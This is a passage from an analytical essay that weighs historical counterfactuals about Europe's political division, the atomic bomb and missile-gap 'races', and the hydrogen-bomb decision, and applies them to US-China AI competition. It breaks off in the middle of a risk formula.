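Scheidel tests how firmly divided Europe was by looking for moments when history could have gone differently. He follows the minimal-rewrite rule and adds a second rule, that the argument must not depend on secondary effects of the change.

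He starts with Rome's rise, which he thinks only an early change could have prevented. Alexander the Great might have turned his army west in the late fourth century BCE and upset the balance of power in Italy. A century later, Rome could field so many men that even Hannibal's victories did not threaten it much. By Koyama's figures, the Roman Republic had about 5 per cent of its population under arms in 225 BCE, compared with about 0.5 per cent in England in 1600.

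Rome came to rule more than 80 per cent of Europe's people, but no later state ruled more than about 20 per cent. Scheidel examines seven periods in which a later state might have ruled a larger share. The table combines his list with obstacles that Koyama and other historians describe.

| Possible second empire | What stood in the way | What would have had to be different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justinian's reconquest of Italy and North Africa, sixth century | Plague, new invasions and too few soldiers | No plague, and a much larger army |
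| Arab expansion, seventh and eighth centuries | The caliphate was about to break up, and Spain left it in 756 | Victory over the Franks, and a caliphate that stayed united |
| The Frankish empire, around 800 | Vikings, Magyars and Muslims attacked from different sides, and Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire | Heirs who kept it whole and could tax it |
| The German emperors, tenth to thirteenth centuries | Nobles, popes and Italian cities resisted them | An emperor strong enough to subdue all three |
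| The Mongol advance, 1240s | Mongol armies needed about ten horses for each man, too many to feed in western Europe | Mongols who could rule far from the steppe |
| The Habsburgs and the Ottomans, sixteenth century | Other powers combined against them | Rivals who failed to combine |
| France from Louis XIV to Napoleon | Other powers combined against it | Rivals who failed to combine, for decades |

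Justinian probably had the best chance of reuniting the Roman Empire, and later attempts would have needed larger changes to history to succeed. After Rome fell, its tax system gradually disappeared from western Europe. Nobles controlled the land and the soldiers, and the Church controlled religion. As well as winning the war, a later conqueror would have had to create a tax system from nothing, break the nobles' power, crush the independent cities and subordinate the Church.

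Even so, at least one success in seven attempts is more likely than success in any single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a lasting empire, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be about 13 per cent. Scheidel can therefore call Europe's division robust only if each chance was very small. That may well have been true of the later attempts, but it is harder to be sure about Justinian's, which was unlucky with the plague.

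Some critics think Scheidel's second rule is too strict, because an early victory might have changed later events in ways that made an empire easier to build. Koyama replies that Scheidel is trying to show only that the chance of an empire was low and falling, and Koyama thinks he succeeds.

But this shows only that Europe was likely to stay divided, not that it needed to be divided to grow rich. The first conclusion even makes the second harder to support, because the more firmly divided Europe was, the more history one has to rewrite to imagine it united, and the less anyone can say about how that Europe would have developed. In Lebow's terms, a united Europe in 1700 is close to a miracle counterfactual. Scheidel has to infer how it would have developed by analogy. His analogy is reasonable, but it rests mainly on one case, the Byzantine Empire, which regulated the economy, managed the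 Church and never adopted the parliaments, guilds or public debt of western Europe.

### What China adds

China is the obvious place to look for evidence about a united Europe. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) offer a mathematical model and some data to explain why China was usually united.

Their model represents a continent as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. Invaders do damage Λ at the edge, and this damage falls to Λ − αt at distance t from the edge, with a minimum of zero. A ruler chooses where to put the capital and how large an army M to pay for. The army costs θM², so doubling its size quadruples the cost. Its strength at distance t from the capital is M − βt². If the army protects less than a certain share of the population, the people revolt.

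Suppose that very strong invaders come from one end only. If two states share the line, the one at the exposed end has to fund its defence from half the continent's taxes, and may go bankrupt. An empire could fund the same army from all the taxes, so it is more likely to survive. Now suppose that weaker invaders come from both ends. An empire has to defend two distant borders from one capital, which is very expensive if armies lose strength quickly with distance (a high β). If there are two states, each can defend the border nearest to it.

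China resembles the first case, since every major invasion before 1800 came from the north, where nomads lived on the steppe. Europe resembles the second, because it faced Vikings to the north, Arabs to the south and Magyars to the east. China was unified for 1,008 of the years between 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300.

Using Chinese records by decade, Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack in a decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, which would mean 16 to 21 points if the effects add up. Because nomads may have chosen to attack when China was divided, the researchers also used droughts and floods to isolate attacks caused by the weather. This gave a larger estimate of about 20 points per attack, but they distrust it because bad weather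 could have affected Chinese unity in other ways.

They could not repeat the test for Europe because the number of states there is available only by century. The model also does not explain why Europe's states kept multiplying after 1100, when the outside threats had receded. They explain this by pointing to the papacy and the independent cities, which had grown strong while Europe had no dominant ruler.

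They conjecture a link to economic growth that differs from Jones's and Mokyr's. When an empire collapsed, the whole country collapsed with it. China's population fell by about 30 million, or a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol conquest. If people keep technical knowledge mostly in their heads, a disaster on that scale destroys some of it. After the fall of Rome, Europe had constant wars but only one comparable collapse, the Black Death. On this account, Europe benefited from having several separate centres because one could survive when another failed, whether or not they competed. Most of the historical evidence can't separate the benefits of having many states from the benefits of rivalry between them, because Europe always had both.

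### Coal, colonies and culture

Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argues that the most advanced parts of China and Europe were about equally prosperous until the late eighteenth century. In his account, Britain then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and because the Americas supplied products that would have taken huge areas of land to produce in Europe. Some scholars instead credit Europe's scientific culture, and others its institutions. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, stress a long contest within each country between the state and a society strong enough to restrain it.

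Scheidel answers that all these explanations depend on the absence of empire. This is fairly convincing for colonies, because competing states had reason to pay for risky voyages, and Genoa, an independent trading city, supplied much of the skill in shipbuilding and navigation. It also fits Mokyr's scientific culture, since Mokyr already includes political division among its causes. It is less convincing for coal, which would have been in the ground under any ruler, although someone still had to invent and improve the steam engine.

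Modern economic growth began only once, so it is hard to test whether rival states were necessary for it. Countries that industrialised later are not independent tests, because they could copy the machines. By 1750, before the Industrial Revolution, Britain had coal, colonies, a parliament, Newtonian science, high wages and hostile neighbours. There is no history in which one of these was missing and the rest stayed the same. Koyama, who has defended the importance of political division in his own research, concedes that "we don't know 'how much it mattered'".

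Even if political division lay behind all the other causes of growth, it would be necessary only if none of them could have arisen in another way. Rome and Byzantium are evidence that a united Europe would have been slow to produce parliaments or a free market in ideas, but they cannot show that it would never have done so. The claim that political division brought growth forward by some centuries fits the evidence better than the claim that growth required it.

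Scheidel also raises the possibility that Europe's advantage came from having had the Roman Empire and then losing it for good, since the shared religion and scholarly language that let ideas cross borders were partly inherited from Rome. He considers whether Europe could have done as well if the Roman Empire had never existed, but admits that this takes him beyond defensible counterfactual reasoning.

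### Other roads to the same result

In *Unmaking the West* (2006), historians try to find changes to particular events that would have prevented the rise of Europe. Tetlock, Lebow and Parker explain in the preface why this is so difficult. Removing the British Empire is not enough if France or the Netherlands would have taken its place. The historian has to block every route to Western dominance, and blocking each one requires further assumptions. The routes that remain after the first change are the second-order counterfactuals that Levy and Lebow discussed in connection with 1914.

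Jack Goldstone's chapter imagines one small change, that William of Orange, who took the English throne in 1688, died in Ireland in 1690 instead of suffering a minor wound. According to the summary in Thompson (2010), *The Lead Economy Sequence in World Politics*, Goldstone thinks France would then have dominated western Europe. French Protestant refugees would no longer have seen Britain as a safe refuge, and the British navy, without a French enemy, would no longer have driven improvements in iron-making. The steam engine and the spinning machines would not have appeared, and the promise of Newton's science would have gone unrealised. Carla Pestana's reply, in the same volume as Goldstone's chapter, reaches the opposite conclusion. Goldstone's argument is vulnerable because Dutch and French engineers had also read Newton and might have developed such machines themselves.

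The Spanish Armada of 1588 raises the same problem. Thompson argues that if Spain had landed its 27,000 veterans, it could have conquered England and then crushed the Dutch revolt, and Europe's competitiveness might have disappeared. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker also think the conquest would probably have succeeded, but they expect that England would have regained its independence fairly soon under Philip II's much weaker successor. If they are right, the conquest would only have delayed the rivalry between states.

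In some counterfactual histories, a similar civilisation still develops by another route. In Barry Strauss's chapter, Persia defeats Greece in battle, but a West eventually develops on Persian and German foundations and resembles the real one in most respects. Victor Davis Hanson, writing about the same battle, disagrees completely.

The editors conclude that the rise of the West was easy to prevent before about 1500, became steadily harder to prevent after that, and was almost impossible to stop after 1800. They chose the turning points partly according to which authors they could find, so their conclusion summarizes expert opinion about a few cases. Even so, if many small changes before 1500 could have prevented Western dominance, then political division, which Scheidel thinks was already secure by then, was far from enough to produce it.

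Song China in the eleventh and twelfth centuries offers a partial test from outside Europe. Thompson calls it the first modern economy, with paper money, large ships and unprecedented iron production. It was also one of several powers in East Asia, and he suggests that military threats encouraged its iron and gunpowder industries. This supports the argument for rivalry, but the same rivals took northern China, with its ore and saltpetre, and the Mongols later conquered the south. In Thompson's alternative history, Song China keeps advancing because it wins and has fewer enemies.

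### What rivalry cost

Until quite late, most Europeans gained little from living in competing states. Many parts of western Europe remained poorer than the most advanced societies of Asia for centuries after their political systems diverged. In 1750 the average European paid 58 grams of silver in tax, or 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence, while the average Chinese subject paid about 12 grams, or 6 per cent. Ko and colleagues' model treats much of the military spending behind these taxes as waste, because without an outside threat an empire would need no army, while rival states would still arm against each other. They also find that China's population grew faster in peacetime.

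Some rival states ruined themselves. Sweden had 8.5 per cent of its people under arms in 1707, and its military power collapsed soon afterwards. People outside Europe suffered as well, since rivalry drove the conquest of colonies. In a 2020 essay on his book, Scheidel mentions the legacy of exploitation, global inequality and environmental damage that critics of the West object to.

China's wars were rarer than Europe's but deadlier. Before 1750, China had five wars that each killed more than five million people, and Europe had two. Whether the benefits of rivalry justified its harms before 1800 depends on how one weighs Europe's constant, moderate losses against China's occasional catastrophes. After 1800, the gains from growth became large enough to outweigh the losses however one weighs them, but they count in rivalry's favor only if rivalry caused the growth.

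### The argument applied to AI

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in a post on X that vigorous competition between AI companies was healthy because it drove innovation, helped the United States to win the AI race and avoided centralised control. Anyone who uses his argument against a joint pause or a single national laboratory has to claim that something valuable would be lost without competition, though Sacks did not say that progress would stop without it.

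Europe's history gives most support to the point about centralised control. A field with several independent centres can survive a bad decision by one of them, as exploration survived Portugal's refusal to back Columbus. The support is weaker for companies than for countries, because a researcher who moves between two laboratories in California stays under the same government, unlike a scholar who fled from France to the Netherlands. The same history counts against the aim of winning the AI race. In Scheidel's account, Europe benefited because no state gained lasting dominance. A country that gained a decisive and permanent lead in AI would look more like Rome than like any of the states that came after it.

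The European evidence suggests that putting all AI research under one authority would probably slow or narrow innovation, which is some reason to be wary of a single worldwide project. But it is of very little help in judging whether AI companies need to compete as hard as they do now, because nobody has separated the effect of intense rivalry from the effect of having more than one centre. A six-month pause observed by all developers would leave all of them in existence.

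Europe's history gives little support to the claim that competition makes AI safer, a claim Sacks's post did not make. Conservative rulers could not coordinate, which protected Galileo's readers but would equally have protected people making something that deserved to be stopped. Europe's resilience also depended on disasters staying local. In Ko and colleagues' model, the damage from an invasion fades with distance from the frontier, so separate states can each look after their own part of the continent. If a failure at one AI developer could harm people everywhere, having more developers would add places where such a failure could start, and distance would not protect anyone from it.

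## Whether the atomic bomb and the missile gap were races

Governments have sometimes rushed to build a weapon because they believed a rival was ahead, and later learned that the rival had barely started. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two such cases as a warning to people who work on AI. In the early 1940s, physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared a German one. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the United States rushed to build its own. Belfield thinks it plausible that the first "sprint" brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought ICBMs forward by around five years.

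These are timing claims with two steps. If the experts had known the truth, they would not have pressed for a sprint, and if they had not done so, the government would not have run one. Showing that the fear was mistaken does not establish either step. It also does not show that the fear was foolish, since a reasonable person with poor information can be wrong.

### The German bomb

The fear had good grounds at first. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a secret project began in the German war office the following April. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world. According to HistoryNet, an Allied raid damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, but the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

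Germany never tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale. The army gave up the project in early 1942, and in June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The German programme cost roughly 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars.

In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the Manhattan Project's costs and timetable to assess whether a determined German effort could have succeeded. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. Separating the rare explosive form of uranium took about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers, and by the end of the war it used nearly 1 per cent of American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and Allied bombers could have reached its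 separation plants.

Plutonium was more feasible because a reactor makes it from ordinary uranium and chemists can then extract it. But Germany produced only about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000. Popp and colleagues think it was barely possible, and very unlikely, that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a large project by about mid-1940. At that point Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. The last realistic date for a German start had therefore passed by the time Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941.

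Nobody in Washington could have known this. Preston (2017) describes Allied intelligence on German research as fragments from many sources, which analysts read with the worst case in mind. Some signs were reassuring. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, saw from German scientific journals in the first years of the war that the leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects, and concluded that there was no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a German paper that suggested great ignorance about fission, but warned that the ignorance might be feigned. Firmer evidence came in November 1944, when an American mission captured the papers of German nuclear scientists in Strasbourg.

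So the belief was reasonable in 1941 but hard to defend by the end of 1944. Belfield largely agrees. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that restates the argument, says the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given the limited intelligence available to them.

The effect of a correct belief about a rival's programme depends on when people come to hold it. In late 1944, the news that there was no German bomb programme to deter changed almost nothing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on learning it. Popp and colleagues attribute this to the project's momentum and the continuing war with Japan.

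A correct belief about what Germany was doing might have mattered more in 1941, because the American effort was still small. Ord finds that the United States spent about 15 million dollars in the first three years and 1.8 billion in the next three. But the increase was prompted by a British report that a bomb would work, and a government that learned this in the middle of a world war might have wanted the bomb whatever Germany was doing. Belfield replies that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all considered the cost and held back, so the American sprint was unusual. This is some evidence for Belfield, though the United States was also the only one of the five that could easily afford it.

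### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap". The danger was a surprise attack on the bombers that carried most American nuclear weapons. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate* in the US State Department's records, analysts calculated that by about mid-1961 a vigorous Soviet programme could severely damage most of the bomber bases in one salvo.

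Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, recalled that he and a colleague declined to join the pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

The estimates below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

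| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Expected by mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 | About 250 |

Belfield, following Ellsberg's memoir, says that an estimate of June 1961 revealed the truth, counting exactly four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The June estimate was actually 50 to 100 launchers. Cabell, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, reported on 6 September that this was "probably too high", and the agencies cut it to 10–25 later that month. The low end of the new range allowed for only a few launchers at the test range and one other site, so four may well be close to the real number. But four was not the official estimate, and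 the Air Force still disagreed.

Cabell also explained the error. Soviet leaders could have deployed many more missiles, but their first model was so cumbersome that they chose to build only a few and wait for a better one. Meanwhile, Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had judged Soviet capacity roughly correctly but misjudged Soviet plans.

It was reasonable to fear a missile gap in 1957 and 1958, but by 1960 the higher estimates of Soviet missiles were harder to justify. The Army and Navy had seen the same evidence as the Air Force and estimated a quarter as many missiles. That April, a group of intelligence officers reported that they could identify only one operational site, the test range. The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate because it would operate most of the new American missiles.

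A correct forecast in 1958 would have been that the Soviet Union would have very few ICBM launchers until about 1962, then many more. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The correct forecast would have removed the reason for rushing, but it would not have persuaded the United States to do without ICBMs.

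Belfield admits that the United States did not slow down when it learned the truth, just as the Manhattan Project had carried on after Strasbourg. He argues that large projects are hard to stop once they have begun. If he is right, good intelligence matters a great deal but has to arrive early. But fear of a rival may have been only one of several motives, in which case even early intelligence might have changed little. Both histories fit either explanation, so any estimate of how much time the sprints saved is uncertain too.

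### A decade and five years

Belfield gives three reasons for estimating a delay of a decade. The United States would not have sprinted to build the bomb without the scientists' advocacy, the spending would have been harder to justify in peacetime, and the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. These are reasons to expect a delay, but they do not show how long it would have been.

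The length of the delay depends mainly on when some country would have committed to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and no country has built a bomb faster. If the United States had started an equally fast project at the beginning of 1946, it would have tested a bomb in mid-1949, four years later than it did. A ten-year delay would have required every capable government to wait until about the beginning of 1952. That is possible, since nobody would have seen a bomb work and a peacetime project might have been slower. But it requires six years of Cold War in which neither side acted on physics that both understood. Four to ten years seems a fairer estimate than a decade.

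Belfield's most hopeful suggestion depends on a delay in the upper part of that range. He wonders whether international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. That would have taken a delay of nearly eight years, and the suggestion also assumes that the Soviet Union would not have built the bomb first.

The estimate of five years for ICBMs rests on a simpler assumption, that the United States would otherwise have waited for the Soviet build-up, which began about five years after the American sprint. The Soviet dates fit reasonably well, since a later estimate published by the US State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. But Belfield's chronology includes a failed American test in June 1957, before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report. The missile gap therefore cannot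 explain why the United States developed ICBMs, although it may explain why the country built so many so soon.

The assumption about waiting is also doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction. If the Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one, both might have come later than Belfield supposes. If the Air Force would have got its missiles anyway, the delay would have been much shorter than five years.

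### When the rival was closer than expected

Belfield mentions that the United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin describes how badly American forecasters did on this question, even though they were watching only one country and already knew how to build the weapon.

In 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates within three months of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb, the last being 15 to 20 years. The physicist Leo Szilard estimated six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, also physicists, estimated five years from 1946. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

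Groves knew more secrets than anyone else, yet his estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was among the least accurate. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to the bomb, or for how much Soviet spies had learned. Gordin thinks the physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they concentrated on the science, the one part of the work that terror could not speed up.

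Many forecasters also did not say which milestone they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1948.

Secrecy had opposite effects in the two periods. Belfield argues that it protected the myth of the missile gap, because outsiders could not check the estimates. In the 1940s it encouraged complacency, because the best-informed people trusted a uranium monopoly that others did not know about. Self-interest also pushed forecasts in both directions. The Air Force predicted an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, predicted a late one.

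Estimates of Soviet missiles later erred in the opposite direction. In March 1963 American analysts reported in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they had no evidence of a Soviet attempt to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States. Both kinds of error occurred together with biological weapons. The United States destroyed its arsenal after 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that it was cheating and secretly built the largest programme in history.

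Belfield chose his two main cases because the fears in them were false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. When a reader raised this objection, he accepted it and said that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to establish a pattern. That is a sensible defence, but it means the essay can show only that a claim that a rival is racing can be wrong.

### When a small chance is enough

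Other readers objected that even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was reason enough to build one first. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose the harm is 100 units if the rival is racing and we hold back. If we sprint, the expected harm from the rival falls to 20, because we will probably get the bomb first. Sprinting also adds 5 units of harm whether or not the rival is racing, counting both the money spent and the danger of having the weapon sooner.

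If p is the probability that the rival is racing, holding back has an expected loss of 100p and sprinting has an expected loss of 5 + 20p. Sprinting is better when p is above 5/80, or about 6 per cent. If the fixed loss from sprinting is 40 instead of 5, p has to be above 50 per cent.

| Chance that the rival is racing | Cost of holding back | Cost of a sprint that does harm of 5 | Cost of a sprint that does harm of 40 |
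| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3 | 5.6 | 40.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 42 |
| 60% | 60 | 17 | 52 |

People who agree about the history can still disagree about the decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone who in 1941 gave Germany a 10 per cent chance of a usable bomb, and thought a Nazi monopoly twenty times worse than an early American bomb, was right to support the Manhattan Project. The discovery that Germany wasn't trying to build a bomb does not make that person's reasoning worse. But by the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and from then on the project needed some other justification.

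Belfield advises people to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they join a sprint. This is too strict as a general rule. With the figures above, waiting for 90 per cent confidence makes sense only if the sprint would do harm of 72 to prevent harm of 80. He may think that is true of advanced AI, where a rushed developer could cause a catastrophe on its own, but that argument has to rest on the dangers of AI, because the two histories do not provide evidence for it.

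His advice to find out whether there is a race holds up better. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is racing and a sprint costs 5, sprinting straight away has an expected cost of 7. If reliable intelligence arrived first, we would sprint only when the rival was racing, and the expected cost would fall to 2.5. The information would therefore be worth 4.5, nearly as much as the sprint costs. It is worth much less if it comes late, or if the rival gains ground while we wait.

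### Whether the United States and China are racing in AI

The American government calls AI development a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leading Democrats have used similar language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing down in a way that would preserve the American lead. He also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects even to this proposal.

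The law professors Arbel and Tokson answer that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They also argue that a leader's discoveries soon reach its competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Liu and Widder (2026) add in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that governments use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and then point to these as proof of the race.

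Statements from China do not settle whether AI is a race. Liu and Widder quote state media celebrating DeepSeek's model for putting China in the lead, while Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, rejects the idea of a race in another state publication. The Soviet record of misleading statements is a reason to discount both. Soviet leaders hinted in 1947 that they had the secret of the bomb, kept quiet when they tested one in 1949, and later exaggerated their missile capability.

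China's actions are better evidence, and they count against the claim that it is not competing. Derek Thompson reports in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that several experts long believed Chinese laboratories were not seriously pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts across fields. That belief has weakened. In leaked remarks from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed the company to building AGI, and the economist Martin Chorzempa points out that its competitor Moonshot has the same goal. Chorzempa thinks the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hardest safety problems to the Americans.

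There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is sprinting towards a single decisive system. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that their main policy is to spread it through manufacturing, science and other industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of the constraints on their industry. The largest constraint is computing power, where *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, although the American lead in research is only a few months.

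China in 2026 therefore resembles the Soviet Union in 1958 more than Germany in 1942. It is a real competitor whose programme is smaller for now than the most alarming accounts imply, but could grow. Belfield's main advice, to check whether the rival exists, is less useful here than it would have been in 1942. It is more useful to ask how much a sprint would reduce the danger from China, and how bad it would be to come second.

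If Chinese companies can copy American advances within months, a sprint gains little. Suppose it lowers the harm from the rival only from 100 to 90. Even a sprint with a downside of 5 is then worth running only if p, the chance of that harm, is above 50 per cent. And p now has to be the chance that China would gain a lasting and dangerous advantage, which is much less certain than the claim that China is competing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that losing to China would be final, because a superintelligent system could disable American cyber and nuclear defences. Sheehan says that nuclear specialists find this hard to believe.

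The case for sprinting is stronger if AI systems start to improve themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes impossible to close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down. Amodei believes that self-improvement has already begun, but he concludes that developers should slow down to keep control of it. The history of the bomb and the missile gap cannot show who is right, because bombs and missiles could not improve themselves.

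## What restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have cost

In the autumn of 1949, just after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the American government had to decide whether to forgo the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union might build anyway. The hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and might release a thousand times as much energy. Some American physicists and politicians wanted to build it in response to the Soviet test. Others thought the United States should not. In 1975 the physicist Herbert York worked out, with dates, what might have happened if the government had taken their advice.

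### The decision

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its panel of scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October. It wanted more atomic bombs, including some for battlefield use, and favoured work on the "booster", an atomic bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. It thought a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, had a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member at the meeting supported an all-out programme.

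Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never produce a hydrogen bomb. They feared it might become a weapon of genocide and hoped American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

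Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" in a minority annex, and proposed that the president invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

The main advocates of the Super were the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon. They argued, according to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that a Soviet Super was only a matter of time, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who was unhappy about the bomb but wrote, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race."

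President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy describes the seven-minute meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman's conclusion that the United States had to build the hydrogen bomb doesn't follow from the answer that the Soviet Union could build one. He couldn't infer from that answer when the Soviet Union would have the bomb, or what it could have done with a short lead.

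### York's two alternative worlds

York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos in designing hydrogen bombs. His counterfactual changes only Truman's decision. The United States does not try to build the Super but works hard on the booster and on better atomic bombs. The Soviet Union still does exactly what it did in reality, at least until August 1953.

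York then considers two scenarios. The Soviet Union gets its first superbomb later than it really did in the "most probable alternative world", and on the actual date in the "worst plausible alternative world".

| Test | Actual history | Most probable world | Worst plausible world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American "King", an atomic bomb of 500 kilotons | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
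| Soviet "Joe 4", a few hundred kilotons, partly from fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 ("Mike", 10 megatons) | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb, a few megatons | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is first | United States, by three years | United States, by roughly one to three years | Anything from an American lead of two months to a Soviet lead of five |

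(York once writes August 1955 for the Soviet superbomb, but his own chronology has November.)

Joe 4 was not a superbomb, though people who think restraint would have been disastrous often point out that it came only nine months after Mike. In a superbomb, a small atomic explosion ignites a separate mass of fusion fuel, which can be as large as the designer likes. Joe 4 used a great deal of expensive atomic explosive to burn a little fusion fuel, and was probably less powerful than King. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap between comparable American and Soviet tests at three years.

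In both branches, American scientists detect Joe 4 at once from its fallout and realise that it was partly thermonuclear. York expects that the government would then have started a very large programme. In reality, 33 months passed between Truman's announcement and Mike. The same interval after Joe 4 would have put the equivalent American test at about April 1956. York thinks the work might have taken less time than it did from 1950, because the booster tests would have supplied data and fast electronic computers had arrived by then.

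He concludes that American security would have been adequate even in the worst plausible world. A country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, so a few months' difference between first tests would not have mattered. The United States also had far more capacity to produce weapons than the Soviet Union.

York's reliance on atomic bombs is reasonable, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the two-thirds power. The General Advisory Committee's figures fit this rule, with 100 to 1,000 times the energy destroying 20 to 100 times the area. A Soviet bomb of three megatons would have had six times the energy of King but destroyed only about 3.3 times the area. The United States had about 1,170 nuclear weapons in 1953 and 2,400 in 1955, while historians estimate that the Soviet Union had about 120 and 200 in those years.

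### What the worst plausible world adds

If York had considered only the most probable world, his argument would depend on a guess about how quickly Soviet physicists would have worked without an American test to spur them. Anyone who thought they would have worked faster could reject his conclusion. But York also considers a world in which they do work faster, and he reaches the same conclusion about security.

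Let q be the probability that restraint would have delayed the Soviet superbomb. Let r₁ be the chance of disaster if it did, and r₂ the chance of disaster if it did not. The total risk is

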